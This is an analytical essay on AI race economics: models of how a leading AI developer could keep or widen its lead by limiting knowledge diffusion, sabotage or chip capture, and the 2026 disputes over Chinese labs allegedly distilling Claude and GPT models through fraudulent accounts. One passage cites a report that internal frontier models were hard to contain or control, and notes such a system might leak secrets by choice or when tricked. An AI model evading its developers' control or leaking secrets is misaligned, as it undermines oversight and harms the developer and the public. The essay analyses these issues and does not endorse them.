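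In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates fitted a model of competing firms to the American economy to compare possible causes of changes in business dynamism, the process by which new firms enter, grow and replace old ones. Weaker diffusion of knowledge from leading firms to lagging ones explained more of the changes than any other cause they considered. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute says it accounts for at least half of the decline in dynamism. EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) also describes how slower diffusion widens the technological gap between an industry's leaders and their competitors.

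This evidence is indirect, because nobody measured *h* itself. The "at least half" is inferred from the model, and it could be wrong if the model leaves out an important cause. Akcigit and Ates also report that the firms that already hold the most patents have been obtaining a larger share of new ones, especially since 2000, and that patents have changed in ways that suggest market leaders use them to block rivals. But large firms might also obtain more patents because they invent more.

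*No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, disputes the explanation. ITIF argues that a wider productivity gap can be beneficial and has not caused innovation to decline. Even if ITIF is right about the effects on the economy, leading firms may still have become harder to copy, and they would have done so without advanced AI.

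### Models of AI races from 2026

Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 patent-race paper, returned to the subject in 2026 with Andrew Koh. In their models, research can cause a disaster that ends every firm's profits, so the firms share an interest in slowing down.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and that stopping is permanent. The risk of disaster rises as the most advanced technology improves. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where further progress would not be worth the risk to a firm even if its rival stood still. If news of a stop is delayed, the firms may go further, and if the delay is long enough, they may never stop. Faster news can also do harm, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

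In their second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can change speed at any time, where 1 is full speed and 0 is a pause. A safety threshold, which represents progress in making AI safe, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the best AI is at or below the threshold, but above it disaster can strike at any time. A firm's profit is e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's, so α measures the gain from its own progress and β measures the damage from its rival's.

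If the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant λ, the results depend on two cutoffs. When λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), permanent pacing, in which both firms keep to the speed of the safety threshold, is not an equilibrium. When λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing at full speed in all circumstances is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. With α = 1, β = 0.95, *g* = 0.5 and time measured in years, the cutoffs are 2.5% and 50% a year. In this wide range, two firms could end up racing although both would prefer to pace. Under pacing, a leader close to the threshold may slow down and let its follower catch up.

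Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag *L* between a firm developing an AI model and releasing it. Rivals learn of the AI model only at release. A firm that secretly goes at full speed while its rival keeps pace with safety gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the rival notices. With a six-month lag and *g* = 0.5, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up, because both firms now move at the same speed and Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't include imitation.

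Between the cutoffs, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and an interest rate of 10% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about seven and a half months if λ is 5% a year, and about 19 months if λ is 10%. Greater danger makes cheating less attractive, so the firms can tolerate a longer lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the lag could be shortened by having an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, work inside each company and track unreleased models.

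Leaving out imitation probably makes secret racing look more rewarding than it would be. If the rival could copy the new model after its release, the cheater would have a smaller lead and less reason to cheat. The cheater could limit copying by keeping its best models internal for longer, but it would earn nothing from them in the meantime.

### Assumptions that fail for AI

Aghion and colleagues treat *h* as a fixed feature of patent law and other institutions, but an AI leader can influence it directly, for example by publishing less. Acemoglu and Akcigit let protection vary with the gap between leader and follower, but a government still sets it. Neither model includes a leader that uses its own technology to lower *h*, so neither can be used to test whether a large lead would reinforce itself this way.

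The models also leave out sabotage. A firm can discourage its rival by getting further ahead, but it cannot make the rival's experiments fail. The version with the factor e^(−ξ*n*) comes closest, because that factor reduces the results of the follower's own research as well as imitation, as sabotage by an increasingly capable leader might. But Aghion and colleagues meant it to represent how much harder it is to catch up from further behind. The leader spends no resources on causing this effect, and the follower cannot defend itself or retaliate.

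Most of these models have only two firms, while an AI leader has many followers, so the models may make a lead look safer than it is. Suppose each of 20 followers has a 3% chance of catching up in a given month, independently of the others. There is then a 46% chance that at least one of them catches up that month. If the leader completely stopped ten of them, the chance would still be 26%.

Finally, these models assume that both firms can get the inputs they need. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, firms can hire any number of workers at the same wage. Acemoglu and Akcigit assume a limited workforce, so wages rise when firms as a whole do more research, but no single firm is large enough to affect them. AI developers, by contrast, compete for a limited supply of advanced chips, and the largest buyers can take enough to leave less for others. A leader that large might slow a follower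 by buying chips before the follower can, even if the follower knew everything the leader knew.

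## A race model in which the leader can slow its pursuer

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower's own research separately from its gains from diffusion, so the model can be used to calculate what a leader would gain by cutting either one. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built it to study how long rival powers could keep up an agreement to pause AI development, but the equation for the follower applies equally well when a leader wants to hold others back.

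### The follower's two sources of progress

In its simplest form, the equation is

follower's progress per month = *a* + δ*G*,

where *a* is the follower's own research, δ is the diffusion rate and *G* is the capability gap. Diffusion stops if the follower draws level. The leader never learns anything from the follower in this model, although real leaders can read what followers publish.

Diffusion here is a steady flow, whereas in the step-by-step model, with its imitation rate *h*, one success could close the whole gap. The equation therefore describes published papers, departing staff and distillation better than the theft of model weights, which could close most of a gap overnight.

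Suppose the leader gains 1 point a month on some capability scale and is 6 points ahead, so the calendar lag is six months. If the follower keeps pace, it also gains 1 point a month. How much of the follower's gain comes from diffusion can't be determined from the lag alone.

### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks by *a* + δ*G* each month. Own research closes the same number of points every month. Diffusion closes the same share of whatever gap is left, so it contributes less and less. If the gap is *G*₀ when the leader stops, then after *t* months it is

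*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time *T*:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*.

The quantity *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower was keeping pace until then, its calendar lag was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time *T* by that lag gives (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, which is close to 1 when the follower relies almost entirely on its own research and rises as it depends more on the leader. The lag and the catch-up time together therefore determine *u* and δ.

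If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2, so *u* is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.13 a month. Of the 1 point that the follower gains each month, 0.8 comes from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. After the leader stops, the gap falls from 6 points to 3.5 after three months, 1.9 after six, 0.7 after nine and zero after 12. The follower's own research closes most of the last 0.7 points.

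If the leader halves one of the two sources when it stops, the catch-up time rises from 12 months to 16.3 (for δ) or 16.4 (for *a*). Halving both raises it to 24 months. That increase is larger than the two separate increases combined, because when only one source is halved, the other partly makes up for it. When both are halved, *u* stays the same and the follower follows the same path at half the speed.

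Blocking knowledge mainly delays the early part of the chase, while damaging the follower's research mainly delays the end. Without interference, the follower closes half the gap in 3.8 months. Halving δ by blocking knowledge raises that to 6.1 months, but halving *a* by damaging research raises it only to 4.4. A leader that fears a rival with almost equal AI should therefore give δ more weight than it would from the catch-up times alone. If the leader stopped the follower's own research completely, the formula would give an infinite catch-up time, but diffusion would still bring the follower within 1.2 points of the leader after a year.

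Which cut adds more time depends on how much the follower relies on the leader. Gan shows that a small percentage cut in *a* adds that percentage of the calendar lag, while the same cut in δ adds that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

If the lag were four months and the catch-up time still 12, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's progress. Halving δ would then raise the catch-up time to 18.6 months, while halving *a* would raise it to 14.8. With a lag of eight months, diffusion would supply 58%, and halving *a* would delay the follower more, with a catch-up time of 18.3 months against 14.5 for halving δ. An error of two months in the measured lag, no larger than the disagreements between published estimates, is enough to change which method looks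 better.

### The gap behind a moving leader

Most leaders have no plans to stop. If the leader moves at a steady speed *v*, the gap changes each month by *v* − *a* − δ*G*. It grows when it is small, because there is little to copy, and shrinks when it is large. In between is a resting gap, where the two effects balance:

resting gap = (*v* − *a*)/δ.

In the example this is (1 − 0.2)/0.13, or 6 points, so the gap stays where it is.

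Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, modeled how the technology people use trails the best available knowledge. They assumed that practice catches up faster when the gap is wider and when managers are better educated, and noted that more educated American farmers tended to adopt new methods earlier. In their model, if the best knowledge improves by 3% a year and the diffusion rate is 10% a year, the best knowledge stays 30% above practice. Any positive diffusion rate eventually stops the gap from growing in relative terms, and more education makes it smaller.

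A leader that keeps moving gains much more from blocking knowledge than one that stops at once, because the gap has time to widen. The table shows both cases for the six-month example.

| Change made by the leader | Catch-up time if it stops at once | Resting gap if it keeps moving | Catch-up time if it stops after reaching the resting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 6.0 points | 12.0 months |
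| Halve δ | 16.3 months | 12.0 points | 24.0 months |
| Halve *a* | 16.4 months | 6.8 points | 17.2 months |
| Halve both | 24.0 months | 13.5 points | 34.4 months |

Halving δ doubles the resting gap, but halving *a* widens it by only 13%, because the follower was getting just a fifth of its progress from its own research and a wider gap gives it more to copy. If the leader stopped the follower's research entirely but left δ unchanged, the gap would still settle at about 7.5 points. After the leader halves δ, the gap takes about ten months to move halfway to its new resting point.

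The follower's own research matters more to a leader that wants to slow down. If the leader's speed *v* is lower than the follower's own research rate *a*, the resting gap is negative, so the follower eventually overtakes. Blocking the flow of knowledge to the follower can delay this but can't prevent it, since δ does not affect whether *v* is larger than *a*. In the example, the leader could slow to about a fifth of its normal speed without being passed. If it also halved the follower's own research, it could slow to a tenth.

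### Which means act on which quantity

Secrecy lowers δ, and sabotage mainly lowers *a*. Taking chips, electricity or researchers also lowers *a*, since the follower has fewer resources for research. Gan uses a similar division, in which algorithmic security lowers diffusion and hardware restrictions lower the speed or growth of the follower's own research.

Some of these actions change more than one quantity. A follower needs chips to distill a model or to try a published method, so a shortage of chips may lower δ as well as *a*. The bottom row of the table may then be a better guide than the row for *a* alone. If the leader uses the captured chips or researchers for its own work, *v* rises too.

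The leader may also have to give up some of its own speed. Suppose that strict secrecy diverts staff time and computation from research and lowers *v* by 10%. In the example, *v* − *a* falls from 0.8 to 0.7 points a month, or 12.5%, so the resting gap widens only if secrecy lowers δ by more than 12.5%. Sabotage widens the gap only if it lowers *a* by more than the leader gives up in *v*. Since *a* is only 0.2 points a month, giving up more than a fifth of the leader's speed would shrink the gap even if sabotage reduced *a* to zero.

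### Gan's simulation and its inputs

The formulas above assume that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant pace. In Gan's full simulation, it speeds up. The follower's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year, and Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research. More capable models also do research faster. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at 1 as at 0.

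Gan again starts from a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. This gives a diffusion rate (δ) of 10.6% a month, with diffusion supplying 81% of the follower's initial progress. Halving δ raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months. This is less than the 16.3 months in the simple formula, because a longer chase gives the follower's own research more time to accelerate. Cutting the follower's own speed by 25% raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. These results can't be used to rank the methods by value, because the cuts differ in size and Gan does not model their costs.

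Growing compute also makes the effect of a one-time cut to the follower's research capacity less lasting. If research capacity doubles every year, halving the follower's capacity sets it back by one year of growth. Gan finds a related effect when both countries pause. The capability gap stays fixed, but the time the follower would need to close it by secretly restarting falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A leader that relies on denying the follower chips would have to keep doing so as supply grew.

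These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any real country. Gan took the two targets from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for regulating American developers. The group judged that the American lead over China was four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan's model assumes the 12-month catch-up time, so citing the model as evidence for it would be circular. Gan labels the 81% diffusion share as implied by the model rather than directly measured.

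The calibration's implied speed for the follower's own research looks low. It is 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability, which would take only 1.7% of the leader's compute. But by Bogaart and colleagues' count, China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Under Gan's rule, a seventh of the compute would give about 37% of the leader's speed. Gan also ran cases in which the follower kept the six-month lag but did more of its own research. At 27% of the leader's speed it caught up in 9.1 months, and at 42% in 7.6 months. If compute is a fair guide, a year is too long an estimate of the catch-up time. National totals are only a rough guide, however, since they include chips that serve customers, and Chinese compute is divided among many developers.

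It is also uncertain whether a follower learns more when the leader is further ahead. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' successive models across different capabilities. Developers improved most in the capabilities where they lagged, but after accounting for the strength of a developer's previous model, the study found no evidence that a stronger rival predicted a stronger new model. Diminishing returns could explain this, since the first improvements in a weak area are often the easiest and a follower could make them without copying anyone. The data can't identify the cause or rule out diffusion, but they show that a shrinking gap is poor evidence of a high δ.

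### When a larger lead also slows diffusion

So far δ has been constant, which guarantees that the gap stops growing somewhere. A more capable leader might instead use its AI to protect its secrets better, so that δ falls as the gap widens. A simple formula for this is

δ(*G*) = δ₀e^(−*kG*),

where δ₀ is the diffusion rate when the gap is close to zero and *k* sets how much each extra point of lead helps the leader to block knowledge. If *k* is 0.05, each extra point lowers δ by about 5%. The formula and the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. They do not come from Gan or from any data.

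Suppose the leader advances 0.6 points a month faster than the follower does through its own research, and δ₀ is 0.1. If *k* is zero, the gap settles at 0.6/0.1, or 6 points. If *k* is 0.05, a wider gap gives the follower more to copy but also makes each part harder to copy. The table shows which effect is larger.

| Capability gap | Diffusion rate δ | Points that diffusion closes each month | Monthly change in the gap |
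|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7.8% | 0.39 | +0.21 |
| 10 points | 6.1% | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| 20 points | 3.7% | 0.74 | −0.14 |
| 30 points | 2.2% | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| 40 points | 1.4% | 0.54 | +0.06 |
| 60 points | 0.5% | 0.30 | +0.30 |

The gap now rests near 10 points. If something widens it to 20 or 30, diffusion closes more than 0.6 points a month and the gap returns to about 10. But past a tipping point of about 36 points, diffusion closes less than 0.6 points a month. The gap then widens, which lowers δ further, and it never returns to 10. Two followers with the same abilities, facing the same leader, could therefore end up in very different positions because one once fell a little further behind.

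When the leader runs away, the follower still improves through its own research, and the gap grows by at most 0.6 points a month. The leader has in effect removed copying from the race, so it wins by being faster.

Diffusion can close at most δ₀/(e*k*) points in a month, where e is about 2.718, and it does so when the gap is 1/*k*. If that maximum is lower than *v* − *a*, the gap has no resting point and grows from any starting size. In this example, that happens when *k* is above about 0.061.

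Economists have found similar tipping points in models of poor countries trying to catch up with rich ones. *Why Technological Spillovers elude Developing Countries* (Wamae, 2006) builds on a 1991 model by Bart Verspagen in which diffusion has the same exponential form, and there is again one stable gap and a larger, unstable one. In this case, knowledge fails to spread because the poorer country lacks the skills to use it, not because anyone is blocking it. Wamae adds that a wider gap leads more skilled people to emigrate, which further weakens the country's ability to learn.

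Some evidence from whole economies supports the idea that distance from the leader can slow diffusion. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compared two equations using data on productivity in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. In one, diffusion is proportional to the gap, so every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader. In the other, diffusion weakens with distance, and a country with too little education falls behind permanently. The data favored the second equation, which implied that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Of those, 22 did fall further behind.

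That success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same data. The threshold was an average of only 1.78 years of schooling, so it has little bearing on AI developers with highly trained staff who are months behind. In their second equation, the outcome depends on the follower's education, not on how far behind it starts, so that equation has no tipping point like the one in the table.

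A leader could get past the tipping point through a temporary burst of speed. Suppose that, in the illustration, its advantage over the follower's own research rises from 0.6 to 3 points a month. If the burst lasts 12 months, the gap grows from about 10 points to more than 37 and keeps widening after the burst ends. If it lasts only 10 months, the gap reaches about 33 points and then slowly shrinks back to 10.

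Sabotage could have the same result without a burst. With *k* at 0.05, diffusion can close at most 0.74 points a month. If sabotage reduced the follower's own research by 0.15 points a month, *v* − *a* would rise to 0.75, just above that limit, and the resting point would disappear. If δ were constant instead of falling as the gap widens, the same sabotage would only move the resting gap from 6 points to 7.5.

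A lead can also reinforce itself by raising *v*. Maggi (1993), in *Technology Gap and International Trade*, models industries in which profits from innovation pay for more research, and firms get better at research and production by doing them. Even in this model, a country that started late can catch up and then take the lead if its labor is cheaper.

The tipping point in the illustration, a gap of 36 points, is far away. If these were points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap would equal three quarters of the frontier's gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. The feedback can also be slow. If *k* rose from 0.05 to 0.07, the resting point would disappear, but the gap would still take about 17 years to grow from 10 points to 36, which would give a follower or its government plenty of time to respond.

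The result also depends on the exponential formula, in which δ falls so quickly that a very distant follower learns almost nothing. If δ were instead δ₀/(1 + *kG*), with *k* still at 0.05, diffusion would close more points each month as the gap grew. The gap would settle at about 8.6 points, with no tipping point. Even with the exponential formula, a small amount of knowledge that the leader can't hide, such as what a released product reveals, would stop a runaway. If such leaks kept δ from falling below 1% a month, a gap that had passed 36 points would stop growing at 60.

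## Secrecy and the flow of knowledge to followers

A leader can lower the diffusion rate δ by closing the channels through which followers learn: publications, staff who talk or change jobs, the leader's products, distillation and theft. Nobody has measured how much knowledge followers gain through each channel. The evidence is best for distillation, because companies that sell access to AI models keep records of how customers use them.

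### Papers, people and products

Even if a leader stops publishing, rivals can often reproduce its work from much less than a full description. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, meaning a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Several other developers released their own within months, some of which took several times less compute to train.

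A breakthrough also encourages other developers to attempt the same thing, which Epoch AI compares to the effect of the first four-minute mile. A leader can't sell a new ability without revealing that it exists, so followers will keep learning what is possible as long as the leader releases its best products. More advanced AI may help them learn even more, since a follower can have its own AI read every paper, examine every product and test many guesses about how it works.

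Leaders and followers both gain knowledge when researchers talk or change jobs. Researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French developer Mistral AI, but others move from smaller organizations to larger ones, and the biggest developers still read academic papers and study open models. A leader that cut its staff off from outsiders would therefore slow its own progress somewhat.

### Copying with a tenth of the compute

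In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI asked whether a developer with so much less compute could make up for it by inventing better methods, replicating the leader's methods or distilling the leader's models. Each of these helps the follower catch up only if it benefits the follower much more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

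The leader is probably better placed to invent new methods. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs. OpenAI and Google, which both had a lot of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models. A shortage of compute does push developers to find efficient methods, though, and DeepSeek has found several.

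Replicating a leader's work spares a follower some of the research, but it takes time. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them the work of finding effective methods.

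Distillation looks the most useful of the three. Epoch AI guesses that it can make a follower's compute go several times as far, though probably not ten times. The evidence includes Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, and which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Human voters also preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although other tests show a wider difference.

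Gan's rule, that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, gives a rough estimate of how much distillation helps a follower. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research at 32% of the leader's pace. If distillation made its compute four times as effective, it would still fall behind, but more slowly, at 63% of the leader's pace for as long as it had a better model to copy.

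### What distillation transfers

DeepSeek used its reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives results Epoch AI collected on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a test of graduate-level science (GPQA). Active parameters are the weights a model uses at each step.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
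| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model kept most of R1's ability with about a twentieth of its 671 billion total parameters. The smallest did well only on MATH, the easiest of the three tests. A follower that tested its copy on MATH alone would greatly overestimate how much it had gained. Distilled models may also do worse on tasks outside the benchmarks, especially those that require recalling many facts.

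*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives a reason to expect distillation to fail on long tasks. A model trained to imitate a stronger one learns only from situations the stronger model gets into. When it makes a mistake of its own, it has no example of how to recover. If the chance of a mistake is ε at each step, the chance of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*. At 1% per step, that is 10% over ten steps and 63% over 100.

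Developers of the best models also hide or summarize the reasoning their models produce before answering, which would be the most valuable material for anyone trying to copy those models.

Followers seem to have partly solved both problems. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude models to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, so that its own model could learn by trial and error from the grades. This gives the student model feedback on its own mistakes, which Taboga assumes it lacks. Even with distillation, however, the follower needs its own compute for the trial and error.

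### The distillation dispute of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On February 23, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

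Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that ran large networks of false accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

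The amount of text was probably large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), while about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1.

Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and reports from other firms. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Fortune (2026) raised the question of a double standard, because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

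In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the state-run newspaper Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in the newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted a Chinese expert, Tian Feng, who called distillation a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

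In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on one widely used index of model ability. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of building it with Anthropic's technology, and China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence of distillation and pointed to the model's technical innovations. *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports a counter-accusation.

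Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) on September 8. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain the discrepancy. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only five weeks before K3 appeared, so this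 data could have influenced little more than the last stages of K3's training.

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The accusations continued in September, when Anthropic published a longer list of seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts one Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

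The volume of copying does not show how much it contributed to Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured that contribution. Taboga wrote in October that Moonshot had neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data in K3. Large-scale distillation probably took place, since several American companies and agencies describe similar methods. The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

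### Attempts to stop distillation

American developers began with their own defenses. Anthropic built software to detect patterns of mass copying, tightened its checks on the kinds of accounts that copiers used most, and started sharing warning signs with other companies. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were cooperating against copying, according to *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

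Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reports that the White House had issued a memo on distillation and that a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such copying is illegal. The three security agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, so that the data is less useful. But a customer who is wrongly suspected pays for worse answers without knowing it.

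These measures had not stopped the copying by summer. The alleged Alibaba campaign began on April 22, two months after Anthropic announced its defenses, and ran until June 5, averaging about 640,000 exchanges a day. The larger numbers may partly reflect better detection.

Followers can also get the outputs without using their own accounts. ClawBeat mentions companies that bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. The conversations may have come from real customers using Claude for their own needs, so a search for suspicious behavior might miss them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct copying may be simple enough to stop but calls the resale of transcripts elusive. Uren (2026) takes a similar view in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

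The leader can use AI to search millions of conversations for signs that someone is copying its model, but a copier can use AI to vary its requests until they look ordinary. The leader's most reliable defense is to sell its best model only to selected customers, or not to sell it at all.

Anthropic's paper *2028* estimates that an American lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the United States stops both distillation and China's evasion of chip controls. The estimate covers both measures together, so it doesn't show what stopping distillation alone would achieve. The figure also warrants some caution because Anthropic would profit from weaker competition.

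### Theft and research without people

Followers may also steal methods or weights. The public accusations of 2026 mostly concern model outputs, which anyone with an account can collect, so they provide little evidence of how much theft helps followers. Advanced AI might make break-ins harder without making people less likely to leak.

Kokotajlo argued in 2025 that a leader whose AI does the research would lose far fewer secrets, because the number of people with sensitive knowledge would fall to zero. A human spy could not join a team made up entirely of AI systems, and keeping those systems from leaking would be easier than keeping an entire industry of people quiet. He also repeated his 2019 point that leaks and spying would not speed up along with research.

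Automating research with AI would probably not cut the number of people who know a company's methods to zero. Managers, security staff and government inspectors have to know something about the research to control it, and any one of them could pass on a simple method. The number would also fall late. Researchers interviewed in 2025 expected AI to speed up human researchers first, then take over parts of their work, and only at the end run whole research projects. But a company that had cut the number from several hundred to a dozen could watch each person much more closely.

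The assumption that AI systems would keep secrets looks less safe than it did in 2025. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). A system that its developer cannot reliably control might leak secrets, either by choice or because an outsider tricked it. The same system may know every important method, so a single leak could reveal more than any employee could.

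A critic of Kokotajlo's argument objected that copying should speed up too, because a follower's AI could use clues from the leader's product instead of designing everything from scratch. Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen if both sides had similar AI. But he had in mind a leader with superintelligence and followers without it, whose engineers would still take months to understand a product that was already obsolete.

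The earlier example, in which the leader is six months ahead, shows how much this matters. The table gives the gap at which the follower would stop losing ground if both sides' own research became 100 times as fast.

| Speed of copying | Resting gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 600 points | 6 months |
| 10 times as fast | 60 points | 18 days |
| 100 times as fast | 6 points | 2 days |

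If copying did not speed up at all, the gap would become enormous even if secrecy did not improve and the calendar lag stayed at six months. It would get halfway there in about five months. Distillation is the channel least likely to stay at human speed because it is already mostly automated. MiniMax switched to a new model within a day, which gives some idea of how quickly a distiller can respond.

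The same critic doubted that spies and hackers account for more than a small part of diffusion, and thought selling and publishing mattered more. If so, removing people from research would leave the main channels open. Kokotajlo expected a leader to close those channels too, by keeping its best AI for itself and selling the second-best.

### What secrecy costs a leader

Researchers disagree about whether companies will keep their most advanced models to themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at leading AI companies. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced models for their own use. The main text reports 20 clear answers about models that can do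 AI research. Half of those 20 people expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the circumstances. The sample was small and not random, so neither figure is a forecast.

Lost sales are the most obvious cost of secrecy. In ten of the interviews, participants mentioned the need for revenue or investment as a reason to release models, and a startup founder pointed out that the companies have to raise billions of dollars every year by showing growth. In another ten, participants mentioned a reason not to release them, because compute used to serve customers is not available for research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If that is right, a leader that is short of chips but has patient investors would lose little by selling less.

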